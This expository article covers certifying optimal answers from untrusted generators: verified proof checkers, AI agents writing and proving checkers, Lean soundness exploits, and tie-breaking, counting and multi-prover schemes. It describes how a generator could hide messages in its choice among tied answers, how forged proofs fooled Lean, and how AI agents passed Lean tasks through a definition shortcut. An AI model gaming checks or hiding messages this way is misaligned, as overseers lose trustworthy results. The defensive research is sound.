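The more common DRAT proofs have no hints, so the checker has to find the useful clauses itself, sometimes among millions. The code that makes this search fast is a likely place for bugs. An untrusted program can do the search beforehand and add the hints, since a wrong hint only makes the checker reject the proof.

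Logs for optimization problems go through the same two stages. VeriPB first rewrites the solver's log in a simpler form, with hints for the propagation steps, and CakePB then checks the simpler log. VeriPB therefore no longer has to be trusted.

### Proving that a checker is correct

A small checker can itself be proved correct. Philipp's theorem for an LRAT checker states that if the checker accepts an input file, the file describes a formula and no assignment satisfies that formula. For the steps shown above, the correctness proof proceeds line by line through the certificate, showing that any assignment that satisfies the original clauses also satisfies each clause the checker adds. No assignment satisfies the empty clause, so if the checker reaches it, no assignment satisfies the original clauses.

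*Certified MaxSAT Preprocessing* (2024) explains that the developers of CakePB proved their checker correct in the proof assistant HOL4. They compiled it with tools from CakeML, a project whose compiler also has a machine-checked proof, so users don't have to trust an ordinary compiler. The paper adds a verified front end that reads maximum satisfiability problems and translates them into CakePB's inequalities, so users don't have to trust the translation either. This version checks that a simplified problem has the same optimal cost as the original.

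CakePB's result is a verdict on the screen, and a mathematician can't use that as a step in a longer formal proof. PBLean, by Szeider, turns a VeriPB log into a Lean theorem instead. It can do this in two ways:

- It can build an ordinary Lean proof in which each line of the log becomes an application of one of 15 proved lemmas. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core that checks every step, then checks the whole proof. This took 20 seconds for the Paley graph with 29 junctions and exceeded a one-minute limit for every graph tested with 37 or more.
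- It can run a checker that Szeider wrote and proved sound inside Lean. Lean compiles this checker, runs it on the log and accepts the result. The graph with 29 junctions takes less than a second, but the theorem now depends on Lean's compiler.

Depending on the compiler is a weakness. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), known bugs in Lean's compiled code have produced proofs of False, a statement from which every other statement follows. Szeider considers the compiler mature but keeps the slower method for users who don't want to trust it.

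PBLean also removes some of the risk in the formal statement. An error in translating graphs to inequalities could make the inequalities contradictory even when the graph contains the set in question. Szeider therefore wrote the translation in Lean and proved that if the inequalities have no solution, the graph has no such set. The final theorems are only about graphs, so a reader can understand and use them without seeing the inequalities. One theorem states that the largest set of junctions with no corridors between them can shrink as Paley graphs grow, from 6 junctions in the 97-junction graph to 5 in the 101-junction graph.

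### Checkers written by AI agents

AI agents, mostly the model Claude Opus 5.5, wrote Philipp's LRAT checker and several others, along with all the proofs of their correctness. No human reviewed the code or the proofs. The work on each type of certificate had three stages:

1. Agents wrote a specification in Isabelle, proved that a checker following it is sound, and had Isabelle generate a reference checker.
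2. Philipp and separate reviewing agents examined the specification. It was then frozen, so that the agents who had to satisfy it could not weaken it.
3. Other agents wrote a faster checker in the programming language Rust. They used Verus, a program verifier, to prove that it meets the same specification.

Verus uses a solver called z3 to decide whether certain formulas are contradictory and accepts its answers without checking them, so the fast checkers seemed to depend on the kind of program they were meant to check. Philipp's agents therefore modified z3 to write certificates. They certified all 3,726 answers that Verus needed for 20 pieces of software, including the three fast checkers. Two checkers accepted 3,710 of these certificates, and a single checker handled the other 16. Every accepted certificate also passed a checker generated by Isabelle, which doesn't depend on Verus, so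 the argument isn't circular.

The other 17 programs were small examples. Nine came from an earlier tutorial by Philipp, and an agent wrote eight to explore Verus's features. As Philipp acknowledges, full coverage of these programs is weak evidence about other people's software.

### A certificate for the best answer set

One of the checkers handles optimality claims from clingo, a solver for answer-set programming. The user describes a problem by rules, and the solver looks for an answer set, which is a set of facts that obeys the rules and in which every fact has a non-circular justification.

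Suppose a cable joins a hospital and a clinic, so each has power if the other does. A generator for the hospital costs 5, and a solar panel for the clinic costs 3. We must power the hospital at the lowest cost. If we read the rules as ordinary logic, we can buy nothing and let the two buildings supply each other. This is not an answer set, because each building's power is justified only by the other's.

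In Philipp's format, a certificate that the lowest cost is 3 works as follows:

1. The checker reads the program and derives a first list of clauses from it. One of them requires the hospital to have power. The certificate can't change this list.
2. The certificate presents an answer, to buy the generator for 5. The checker confirms that it is an answer set and from now on looks only at costs below 5.
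3. The certificate presents a better answer, to buy the panel for 3. The checker confirms this too and lowers the limit, so that only costs below 3 remain.
4. The certificate adds two clauses that follow from this limit: there is no generator, and there is no panel.
5. The certificate names a set of facts that might support only each other, in this case "the hospital has power" and "the clinic has power". The checker adds a clause stating that if the hospital has power, there is a generator or a panel. A theorem proved in Isabelle justifies such steps for every set of facts.
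6. The certificate adds the empty clause, with a hint. The hospital has power, there is no generator and there is no panel, so the clause from step 5 is false.

Therefore, no answer set costs less than 3, and the last answer presented is optimal. Without step 5, the clauses would have a solution of cost 0, in which the two buildings supply each other, and the proof would fail.

Philipp tested the format on about 3,400 programs with many combinations of clingo's settings. In 322 runs the solver wrote no proof because the format didn't support the settings. Of the other 15,693 runs, 2,987 ended with a claim of optimality. Both the Isabelle checker and the Verus checker accepted the proofs from 15,662 runs, and the remaining 31 produced no valid proof. Writing the proofs made solving about 16 per cent slower. The agents had tested the format on programs from the same collections during development,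 so coverage could be lower on unfamiliar problems.

These certificates also start from a program in which another tool, the grounder, has replaced each general rule with all its individual cases. Philipp doesn't certify this step. If the grounder omits a possible purchase, the claimed optimum can be wrong even if the certificate is flawless.

### Defects in solvers, checkers and reviews

Philipp's agents compared their checkers with other tools and found soundness defects in three existing proof checkers and five solvers. The three proof checkers accepted "proofs" of contradiction for formulas that have solutions. Several solvers reported no solution when one existed. For certain programs, clasp, the solver inside clingo, also reported an answer as optimal when a better one existed. Philipp informed the maintainers of most of the affected tools in November 2026, and some fixed the problems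 within days.

The fifth solver, Sundance, instead ignored commands that withdraw earlier assumptions, so it could find a contradiction using an assumption no longer in force. Its proof was then correct for the wrong problem, and Philipp's own verified LRAT checker accepted it. A checker can avoid this only by reading the original problem instead of the solver's version.

The agents' own work had defects too. Certifying an answer from z3 proves that a formula is contradictory, but it doesn't prove that the formula correctly expresses the condition Verus needed to check. The agents therefore defined the meaning of an intermediate language that Verus uses, and wrote a program to compare each formula with its source. Independent reviewers examined this definition six times and rejected it in four of them, although the comparison program had reported complete success in every round. In the fourth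 round, a reviewer constructed a false claim that passed the whole system, because two trusted programs interpreted the same piece of text differently.

Philipp calls this episode the strongest evidence for the system's design, since independent review found what the agents' own tests had missed. It also shows that those tests provided little evidence. The definition eventually passed review, but nobody knows how many more reviews it would take to find another error, if there is one.

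The code that reports the verdict can also be wrong. One experiment produced a checker that printed "verified" every time it rejected a certificate. Later, to test the checkers, Philipp's agents damaged the reporting code in six ways, and Verus approved all six versions because the proof did not cover that code. The agents then extended the proof to cover the choice of verdict, and Verus rejected all 23 damaged versions in a new test. The few lines that print the verdict are still unproved, so the system now refuses changes to the files that contain them.

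The agents wrote almost 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust. The specifications that a human has to review come to about 5,100 lines, but the trusted parsers, drivers and output code add about 8,500 more that no human has read. Philipp relies on second implementations and systematic tests for the parsers, though one parser has no second implementation yet. The specification requires that accepted proofs be correct, but a dishonest author could still satisfy it with a checker that secretly rejects certain correct proofs.

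### Proof assistants and hostile proofs

A verifier who distrusts the generator might prefer a proof written in a proof assistant such as Isabelle or Lean. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) compares two traditional reasons to trust these systems. Some systems store each proof in full detail, so that a sceptic can check it with an independent program. Others, including Isabelle, keep only the theorems and rely on a small kernel, the only part of the program that can create them. These systems need less memory, but the sceptic has to trust the kernel.

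Neither design was originally meant to defend against someone trying to cheat. Paulson considers a contractor who hides gaps in a verification, perhaps by tampering with how formulas are displayed, and writes that building a proof assistant against such threats "smacks of paranoia". But Lean's official reference manual now distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, and counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

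Critics object, with good evidence, that proof assistants are not built to withstand an adversary. A Lean file can run arbitrary code while Lean processes it, so it can tamper with the reports that users rely on. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) describes a system that read the list of a proof's axioms from a printed log. Because a file could forge this list, the system accepted a proof of False. It now gets the list directly from Lean. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits used a fault outside Lean's kernel to display a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem with Lean's marks of approval beside it (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026).

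The kernel also had faults. Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026 report one that a researcher found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. According to the developers' account, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the false proof passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, by exploiting an unrelated bug in each. Lean's release notes for version 4.34.0, from September 2026, list three more ways to prove False, all found by OpenAI's internal models.

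Lean's developers reply that these were fixable errors in programs, not errors in Lean's logic. They had a fix for the bug behind the Collatz proof an hour after receiving the report. All three faults from September required specially constructed input, so ordinary users would not have triggered them by accident.

For proofs that may be malicious, the manual recommends a tool called comparator. The verifier writes the theorem statement in a trusted file. Comparator processes the generator's file in an isolated environment and exports the proof. It then has the kernel recheck the proof outside that environment and confirms that the theorem proved is the one in the trusted file. Comparator would have stopped the fault reported on 22 July. It would not have stopped the one behind the Collatz proof, as Lean's release notes of 28 July 2026 acknowledge. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have stopped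 that fault.

A second checker helps only as far as its errors differ from the first one's. Lean4Lean, a version of the kernel written in Lean itself, shared the bug behind the Collatz proof. According to the Lean project's page on it, Lean4Lean derives directly from the official kernel and isn't really independent. It is still useful because Carneiro, in *Lean4Lean*, is using it to prove that Lean's checking procedure is correct. That work has already exposed a soundness bug, since fixed.

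The critics were right about Lean as it stood in the summer of 2026. But its faults are no reason to think a robust proof assistant is impossible. A kernel is a fairly small program with a precise task, and each repair is permanent. AI models are also making the remaining faults much easier to find, for both defenders and attackers.

For many optimality claims, the verifier can avoid most of this danger by checking a VeriPB log instead of a Lean file. The log is a list of steps and contains no code for the checker to run, so it gives a hostile generator far fewer opportunities. Importing the log into Lean with PBLean's faster method loses part of this advantage, because that method relies on compiled code and comparator can't check proofs that do.

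### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Comparator assumes that the theorem in the trusted file is the one the verifier cares about, which no proof checker can test. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that a group of AI agents passed 34 of 71 Lean tasks without a real proof because of a shortcut in a definition. It also cites an audit that found hundreds of defects in collections of Lean problems, including statements that are true only because their conditions can never be met.

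AI systems are not yet reliable judges of such errors. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalize part of statistics, three false statements survived several rounds of review by the AI agent trying to prove them. The agent kept failing and proposed increasingly large changes to the proofs. A human eventually found counterexamples to the statements. The paper recommends that people review each statement before anyone tries to prove it and treat repeated failure as a sign that the statement may be wrong.

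Part of this work can be automated. The system in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) looks for a counterexample whenever its proof attempts stall, and sends the statement back for review if it finds one. This catches false statements, but not true statements that differ from what the author intended.

Reading the statement is much less work than reading the proof. In 2026, OpenAI released ten mathematical results with Lean proofs. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, points out that a reader could check the twelve formal statements listed in the release instead of 249 pages. At that time, only AI agents had reviewed the statements.

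Some errors in the statement of an optimality claim are easier to catch than others. Suppose the formal model of the museum omits the corridor between junctions 5 and 1. Two guards, at junctions 2 and 4, are then enough, and a certificate can prove that this is the minimum. Anyone who compares the two positions with the floor plan will notice the unguarded corridor. The lower bound of two is still true of the real museum, though it is weaker than it could be.

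Now suppose the model wrongly requires a guard at each of junctions 1, 2 and 3. The corridor between 4 and 5 needs one more guard, so the certified minimum is four. These four guards cover every real corridor, so checking them against the floor plan reveals no error. But the museum needs only three. AlphaDev's claim about 17 instructions failed similarly, because the search had excluded instructions that the published claim allowed.

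The lower bound holds for the real problem if every valid real answer has a counterpart in the model whose objective value is no higher. A verifier who checks the witness against the real problem should therefore concentrate on whether the model leaves out valid answers or assigns them too high a value.

### Checking a model that an AI agent has rewritten

When both versions of a problem are formal, a program can check this condition. AI agents now rewrite optimization models to make them easier to solve, and an agent that drops or adds a requirement may appear to have done well. *RPX* (Bai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for these rewrites that handles linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers.

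In their example, a company can send q = 0, 1 or 2 units through two links in a row. Opening the first link costs 1, opening the second costs 2, and each unit delivered earns 2. The original model has yes-or-no variables a and b for opening the two links, and minimizes a + 2b − 2q subject to q ≤ 2a and q ≤ 2b. An agent replaces a and b with a single variable z for opening both links, and minimizes 3z − 2q subject to q ≤ 2z. The certificate has to show how to turn any valid answer of either model into a valid answer of the other that costs no more.

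1. From the original to the new model, keep q, and let z be 0 if q = 0 and 1 otherwise. If q = 0, the new cost is 0, and the original cost can't have been lower. If q is at least 1, then 2a ≥ 1, so a is at least ½. Since a is a whole number, it must be 1. The same argument shows that b = 1, and both models have the cost 3 − 2q.
2. From the new model to the original, keep q and let a and b both equal z. The cost stays the same.

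The first part guarantees that any lower bound for the new model is also a lower bound for the original. The second guarantees that the best answer to the new model leads to an equally good answer to the original. Together they prove that the two minimum costs are equal. The models can still have different answers, and here they do, because the original also allows the company to open a link and send nothing.

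RPX works out from the two models which conditions the certificate must prove, so the agent can't leave one out. It doesn't solve either model. Bai and colleagues tested it on 240 problems from a standard collection, each paired with a version rewritten by an AI agent, and it certified all 240 pairs. The median check took 0.312 seconds and the longest 57.8 seconds. In one case the agent had reduced a table from 27.3 million nonzero numbers to 138,331. RPX also rejected all 12,544 deliberately invalid certificates.

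The certificates establish only that the two minimum costs are equal. To learn the minimum, the verifier still needs an optimality certificate for the rewritten model, which may be much easier to produce than one for the original. RPX is also part of the trusted base, and nobody has yet proved its 3,893 lines of code correct.

RPX can compare the rewritten model only with the original model, which someone also had to write. Bai and colleagues say that a translation from ordinary language needs separate validation. In the museum example, a person who knows the building still has to compare the list of corridors with the floor plan and decide whether the number of guards is what the museum wants to minimize.

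## Ties between optimal answers and the choice left to the generator

A certificate of optimality proves that no answer is better, but others may be equally good. For example, the museum with five junctions in a ring needs three guards, and five different placements work. A generator that has to return an optimal placement can still choose among these five.

If N answers are tied for optimal, the generator's choice among them can carry up to log₂ N bits of information. For example, if the generator and an accomplice have numbered 4,096 (2¹²) tied answers in advance, the generator can send any 12-bit message by returning the answer with the corresponding number. Even without an accomplice, the generator can pick the tied answer that is worst for the user in some respect the specification doesn't mention.

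Ullrich and Hack counted 5,602 shortest programs for sorting three numbers, so a generator can encode log₂ 5,602 ≈ 12.5 bits in its choice of program. A generator that writes a thousand such routines could hide about 1,500 characters of text in them, although each routine is provably as short as possible. For four numbers, Ullrich and Hack found 2,233,360 shortest programs, enough to encode about 21 bits in each choice. The true number may be higher, because this search used a shortcut that can miss programs.

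When a problem has independent parts, the total number of optimal answers is the product of the numbers for each part. The museum with 100 separate rings has 5¹⁰⁰ optimal placements of its 300 guards, so the generator can encode 232 bits of information in its choice of placement.

These figures cover only the answer. The generator can also choose among certificates, since a solver can usually prove the same bound in many ways. It is therefore safest if only the checker reads the certificate. The generator can also refuse to answer, and no tie-breaking method removes that choice.

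### The first answer in dictionary order

The verifier can announce a tie-breaking order before the generator starts. Five digits represent each placement of guards, one for each junction, with 1 for a guard and 0 for none. In dictionary order, the optimal placements are 01011, 01101, 10101, 10110 and 11010. The verifier accepts only the first, which has guards at junctions 2, 4 and 5.

The generator now has to prove a second lower bound, that no placement of three guards comes earlier in the order. This is easy in the ring. Any earlier placement would also begin with 0, meaning no guard at 1, so it would need guards at 2 and 5 and a third at 3 or 4. The only two such placements are 01011 and 01101, and 01011 comes first.

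A single objective can express both bounds:

32(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅) + 16x₁ + 8x₂ + 4x₃ + 2x₄ + x₅.

The last five terms add up to at most 31, so using one fewer guard always outweighs them. The minimum is 3 · 32 + 11 = 107, and only 01011 reaches it. A VeriPB log that proves a lower bound of 107 therefore proves that this placement is optimal and that it comes first among the optimal placements.

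The new objective changes which shortcuts the solver may use. Under the old objective, the solver could add x₁ ≥ x₂ because of the ring's symmetry, but this would now rule out 01011. It may add x₂ ≥ x₁ instead, because the mirror image of any placement that violates this inequality comes earlier in the order. Similarly, a search for the first program has to keep the earliest of several equivalent unfinished programs, while a search for the minimum length may keep any one of them.

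The weights double with each variable, so with 1,000 variables the largest has about 300 digits. Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues (2025), in *Faster Certified Symmetry Breaking Using Orders With Auxiliary Variables*, point out that a single inequality comparing two strings of n digits this way takes at least n² bits. They extended VeriPB with extra variables that record whether the two strings agree up to a given position, so the description grows only in proportion to n. Their proofs guarantee only that at least one solution remains after a solver discards symmetric copies, so they do not prove uniqueness by themselves.

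For some problems the verifier can break ties without further help. On the original map of four towns, the drives A–B–C and A–C are both 7 km long. The shortest distance to C is 7 km from A, 4 km from B and 5 km from D. At each town, the driver considers only the roads that reduce the remaining distance by their full length, and takes the one that comes first alphabetically. From A the driver takes the road to B, so the alphabetically first shortest drive is A–B–C. Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden use the same step-by-step choice for paths with the fewest steps in *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (2017), and show that it works even for a verifier with very little memory.

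For NP-complete problems, nobody knows a short certificate that a solution is the first in dictionary order. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a different tie-breaking rule would probably not help. Suppose that for some NP-complete problem, a conversation with a fixed number of messages could lead the verifier to one particular solution, and no generator could make it accept another. The polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its third level, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely. The argument resembles a tournament:

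1. Combine two questions, x and y, into one: "Does x or y have a solution?" The particular solution that the verifier reaches solves x or y, and we call that question the winner.
2. Consider all questions of a given length that have solutions. In any tournament, some contestant loses at least half of its matches. Put that question on a list, set aside the questions that beat it, and repeat with the rest. The list stays short, and every question with a solution is on it or beats something on it.
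3. A question without a solution loses to everything on the list. These losses are a short certificate that it has no solution, provided that the verifier has the right list for that length.

More rounds of interaction avoid this obstacle. The generator can use the sum-check protocol to prove that zero answers either have a cost below c or have cost c and come before its own answer in the order.

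In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), Paul Christiano proposed asking untrusted AI systems for whichever of the shortest proofs comes first in order. He later wrote that the scheme does not work.

### Canonical forms

Some ties are only different ways of writing the same answer. A round trip can start at any stop and go in either direction, so the tour of 81,998 Korean bars can be written in 163,996 ways, which gives the generator 17.3 bits of choice. The verifier can remove this choice by rewriting the tour in a canonical form, a standard way of writing equivalent answers. Here, the canonical form starts at bar number 1 and continues to whichever neighbour on the tour has the lower number. This needs no further lower bound, because the verifier computes the canonical form without the generator's help.

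Many of the 5,602 sorting programs also differ only in the order of their instructions or the names of their registers. Ullrich and Hack found only 23 combinations of commands among them. If all programs with the same combination were equivalent, a canonical form would reduce the choice from 12.5 bits to 4.5. But they say only that many are, so more than 4.5 bits may remain. A more precise specification also reduces the choice. Ullrich and Hack counted 33,612 programs, six times as many, before they required the registers to hold the sorted numbers in ascending order.

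Canonical forms are harder to find when the answer is a network, because its junctions have no natural numbering. One could try every numbering, write each resulting table of connections as a string of zeros and ones, and choose the first string in dictionary order. The generator would then have to prove that no other numbering gives an earlier string. *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (Banković, Drecun and Marić, 2021) presents certificates for a more practical canonical form, found by a search that singles out one junction at a time and separates the others by how they connect to it. For each skipped branch of the search, the certificate shows either that another branch has a better score or that a symmetry of the network turns the skipped branch into an earlier one.

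These certificates can be long. Drecun (2026), in *An algorithmic construction of Nullstellensatz certificates for graph automorphism groups*, notes that no known type of certificate is always short for the claim that two networks differ in more than their numbering. But a short conversation can prove that claim. The verifier secretly picks one of the two networks, renumbers it at random and asks the generator which one it was. If the networks differ only in their numbering, the generator can do no better than guess.

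Goldwasser and colleagues use such conversations to give the verifier a complete description of a network's symmetries. The verifier can then convert any matching between the junctions of two equivalent networks into the first one in dictionary order, so the generator gains nothing by choosing which matching to send. Drecun offers a conventional certificate for the same description. The certificate derives the contradiction 1 = 0 from equations stating that a further symmetry exists, and it is practical for networks with hundreds of junctions.

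### Random constraints that leave one answer

In 1986 Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani found a way to break ties at random. For each constraint, the verifier tosses a coin for every digit of the answer to decide whether to include it. A final toss decides whether the number of ones among the included digits must be even or odd. Two such constraints are enough to isolate a placement in the ring:

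- An even number of guards at junctions 1 and 3 together. This leaves 01011, 10101 and 10110.
- An odd number of guards at junctions 2, 3 and 5 together. This leaves only 10110.

Each answer satisfies a random constraint with probability ½, so each constraint halves the number of answers on average. After r constraints, the expected number of survivors is λ = N/2ʳ, which is about one when r is close to log₂ N. An average of one doesn't guarantee that exactly one answer survives, but Ben Daniel (2026), in *Near-Inverse-Linear Barriers for Explicit Affine Witness Isolation*, gives a short proof that this happens with probability at least λ − λ²:

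1. Let Z be the number of survivors. Its expected value is λ.
2. Any two different answers both survive with probability 1/4ʳ. The expected value of Z(Z − 1), the number of ordered pairs of survivors, is therefore N(N − 1)/4ʳ, which is at most λ².
3. The quantity Z − Z(Z − 1) equals 1 if Z = 1, and is zero or negative for every other value of Z. Its expected value is at least λ − λ², so the probability that Z = 1 is at least that high.

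For the 5,602 sorting programs and 14 constraints, λ is about 0.34, and the probability that exactly one program survives is at least 22 per cent. The verifier therefore needs fewer than five attempts on average.

This method also makes the result unpredictable. Any particular program survives all 14 constraints with probability 1/16,384, so a successful attempt isolates that program with probability at most about 1 in 3,700. If one of the 5,602 programs is harmful, the generator can't steer the verifier towards it. With dictionary order, the harmful program might come first.

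The generator must prove that no second answer of cost c satisfies the constraints. It must also prove the lower bound for the original problem, without the constraints, because they may have excluded all the best answers. For each failed attempt, it must provide either two answers of cost c that satisfy the constraints or a proof that none does. Otherwise the generator could control which answer is selected by reporting false failures until the constraints happened to isolate a particular one.

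If the verifier doesn't know N, it has to guess r, and for answers of n digits the probability of success falls to about 1/n. An efficient procedure for choosing such constraints probably can't do much better, even if it reads the problem first. Ben Daniel proved that if one always succeeded with probability at least 1/n^0.99, for example, every problem in NP would have polynomial-size circuits, which complexity theorists consider unlikely. This barrier doesn't apply if a powerful generator supplies a certified count of the tied answers, since the verifier can then calculate r.

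### Limiting the number of acceptable answers

When uniqueness cannot be achieved, the verifier can require a proof that at most M answers are acceptable. The generator's choice then carries at most log₂ M bits of information.

Fichte and Szeider's *count-catcher* (2026) turns certified counts into Lean theorems. Each certificate contains a circuit that adds the counts of mutually exclusive cases and multiplies the counts of independent parts. In the ring, two optimal placements have no guard at junction 1 and three have a guard there, so there are 2 + 3 = 5. For the museum with 100 rings, the circuit multiplies 100 fives without listing any of the 5¹⁰⁰ placements. An upper bound needs only a proof that the circuit covers every acceptable answer. If it also covers some unacceptable ones, the bound is higher than necessary but still correct.

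Counting can take far more work than finding one answer. A Latin square of order 8 is an eight-by-eight table in which each of eight symbols appears once in every row and column. Fichte and Szeider proved that there are 108,776,032,459,082,956,800 of them, so a generator asked for any one of them could hide 66 bits of information in its choice. The proof used about eight terabytes of certificates. In a test on 180 formulas from a counting competition, they proved the counts for 96. They also found that an existing checker without a correctness proof reported a wrong count for 7 of 91 certificates.

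A certified count can also prove uniqueness. Fichte and Szeider showed that, apart from renumbering, only one network with 13 junctions has no three junctions all connected to each other and no five all unconnected. A generator asked for this network could still number its junctions in 119,750,400 distinguishable ways, enough to encode almost 27 bits, so the verifier would also need to require a canonical form.

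An approximate count is often good enough, because an error of a factor of two changes the limit by only one bit. In *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024) add random even-or-odd constraints until only a few answers remain, count these, and double the result once for each constraint. If ten constraints leave six answers, the estimate is 6 · 2¹⁰ = 6,144. They repeat this several times and take the median, which is within a chosen factor of the true count with a chosen probability. A trusted source supplies the random bits, and the certificate has to show that the count includes all the remaining answers. Their checker certified 84.7 per cent of the test problems for which the counter had produced certificates, under the same time and memory limits as the counter.

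Limiting the generator's choice to a few bits prevents it from hiding a long message or a program in that choice. The limit offers less protection against a harmful answer, because a single bit is enough to choose the worse of two answers. If there are few acceptable answers, the verifier can ask for all of them, with proof that the list is complete, and pick one at random or by another test, such as speed.

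### Unique answers that do harm

A unique optimal answer can still be harmful if the specification allows harmful answers. Ullrich and Hack define a sorting program as correct if its output is in ascending order, with equal numbers allowed, and contains the same numbers as the input. Suppose someone leaves out the second condition and asks for the shortest program that sorts two numbers. A single instruction that copies one number over the other is then enough, because two equal numbers count as ascending. A tie-breaking rule can settle which number the program overwrites, and a certificate can prove that no shorter program meets the specification. The generator then has no choice about which program to return, but running that program still overwrites one of the input numbers.

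## What several generators together can and cannot certify

A verifier who doubts one generator can ask several. The simplest way to combine their answers is to check each one, discard the invalid ones and keep the best of the rest. If three generators propose round trips of 25, 18 and 23 km through the four towns, the verifier keeps the 18 km trip. The result is never worse than the best generator's answer, and the verifier doesn't need to know in advance which generator is best. A faulty or dishonest generator can waste the verifier's time, but its answer can't displace a better valid one.

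However, this method doesn't prove a lower bound. If all three generators propose the 23 km trip, this shows only that the minimum is at most 23 km, which one proposal alone would have shown.

The verifier can combine lower bounds in a similar way, by keeping the highest one that has a valid certificate. The two halves of an optimality claim can then come from different generators. For the museum with five junctions in a ring, suppose one generator finds a placement of three guards but has no proof that it is optimal. Another finds only a placement of four guards but proves that at least three are necessary. Together they certify that three is optimal, which neither does alone. Asking more generators therefore makes it more likely that the verifier will receive a certificate. If none supplies one, the best proved lower bound does not change.

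### Levin's universal search

In the extreme case, the verifier uses every possible program as a generator. Leonid Levin found in 1973 that this method is, in one sense, the best possible. According to *Levin's Great Discoveries* (2011), his theorem states that every search problem has an algorithm whose running time is optimal up to a constant factor and an added term polynomial in the length of the input. A search problem is one whose solutions a checker can recognize quickly, such as finding a factor of a large number.

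*Universal Search* (2003) describes a simple version for factoring. The search lists all programs, gives half of the computing time to the first, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third and so on, and stops as soon as one outputs a factor. If program number i is the fastest, the search takes at most 2ⁱ times as long as that program alone. This multiple may be enormous, but it is the same for every number to be factored.

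A common refinement gives a program of l bits a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the total running time. Hutter (2002) explains in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* that the search then takes at most 2ˡ times as long as the program needs to find its answer and check it. If a program of 100 bits, or about a dozen characters, needs a microsecond to do both, the search is guaranteed to finish within about 40 million billion years.

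Each bit that the programming language wastes doubles this time. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin (2022) nevertheless suspects that the constant factor need not be huge. He reasons that human brains evolved for jumping in trees but can prove Fermat's Last Theorem, so they may contain an efficient general method of search. Levin calls this just a feeling and instead poses the precise question of whether every algorithm for colouring networks with three colours can be made ten times faster on some infinite set of networks.

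Using universal search to look for a better answer, like keeping the best checked answer, cannot certify optimality. If an answer with a value below c exists, the search will eventually find it. If none exists, the search runs forever, and the verifier can never conclude from it that c is the minimum. The verifier should instead search for an answer together with a certificate of its optimality. If the checker accepts some such pair, universal search finds one as fast as the best program for finding such pairs, up to the constant factor.

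Levin's theorem is consistent with Blum's result that some tasks have no fastest program, because the answers to Blum's tasks can't be checked quickly. Hutter's algorithm also covers such tasks. It searches for proofs that a program is correct and finishes within a certain time, and it runs only programs with such proofs. Its running time is at most five times the proved time bound of any such program, plus a constant multiple of the time needed to calculate that bound, plus a fixed start-up time. The start-up time more than doubles with each additional bit in the proof, so this algorithm is no more practical than Levin's.

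### When a rival's silence is evidence

Real generators can also compete. Suppose one claims that k is the least possible cost, and the verifier invites rivals to refute the claim by presenting an answer with a lower cost. If a rival does, the verifier can check the answer and reject the claim without trusting the rival. If none does, the claim remains unproven, because a lower-cost answer may exist that no rival presented.

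The rivals may be silent because k is the minimum, or because a better answer exists but every rival either fails to find it or withholds it. The verifier receives the same messages in both cases, so any rule that accepts the claim in the first also accepts it in the second, where it is false. Silence therefore proves that k is the minimum only under the assumption that, if a better answer exists, at least one rival is able to find it and willing to show it.

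In practice, the verifier may think this assumption likely but not certain. Let m be the probability that no rival would submit a better answer even though one exists. If none exists, no rival can submit one, so by Bayes's rule the absence of a better submission multiplies the odds that a better answer exists by m. If the odds were even and m is 0.3, they fall to 0.3 to 1, a probability of about 23 per cent. If m is 1, the odds don't change, however many rivals took part.

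In the few weeks before Neri beat AlphaDev's program for sorting three numbers, nobody had published a shorter one. This was weak evidence that none existed, because few people had yet had both the time and a reason to look.

A verifier can estimate m by giving the rivals some claims it knows are false and counting how often they all fail to refute one. The estimate is reliable only if the rivals can't distinguish these tests from real claims. Rivals that can coordinate may also agree to withhold better answers.

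### Rivals before a referee

Some disputes can't be settled by presenting a single cheaper answer. Suppose the verifier wants to know how many answers are tied for optimal. Two generators run the same counting program and report different totals. The verifier can find out which total is wrong without repeating the count:

1. The verifier asks both generators for the state of the program halfway through the run.
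2. If the two states differ, the first disagreement lies in the first half. If they are the same, it lies in the second half.
3. The verifier repeats this with the half that contains the disagreement. For a run of 10¹⁵ steps, 50 such questions narrow the dispute to a single step, where the generators agree on the state before it but not on the state after it.
4. The verifier carries out that one step and sees which generator is wrong.

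If at least one of the two generators is honest, the other total is correct, and the verifier doesn't have to know beforehand which one to trust. Short cryptographic fingerprints can replace states that are too large to send. This method takes the generators far less work than producing a cryptographic proof of the whole run, since they only have to run the program and be able to reproduce its intermediate states.

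Complexity theorists study such disputes as refereed games. A randomized, polynomial-time verifier exchanges private messages with two provers who argue for opposite answers, and the theory assumes that the prover who is right follows the rules. In *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, Kol and Raz (2014) credit Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian with determining which questions the verifier can settle. With one round of questions and answers, it can settle exactly those in PSPACE. With polynomially many rounds, it can settle exactly those in EXP, the class of questions that a computer can answer in exponential time. One question in EXP is whether a given move leads to the quickest forced win in chess on an n-by-n board.

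A single prover can also convince a verifier of any true answer in PSPACE, but this takes many rounds. Gutoski's *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010) notes that one question and one reply would not be enough unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Competition therefore reduces the number of rounds needed, and with many rounds it probably also lets the verifier settle more problems, since most complexity theorists believe that EXP is larger than PSPACE.

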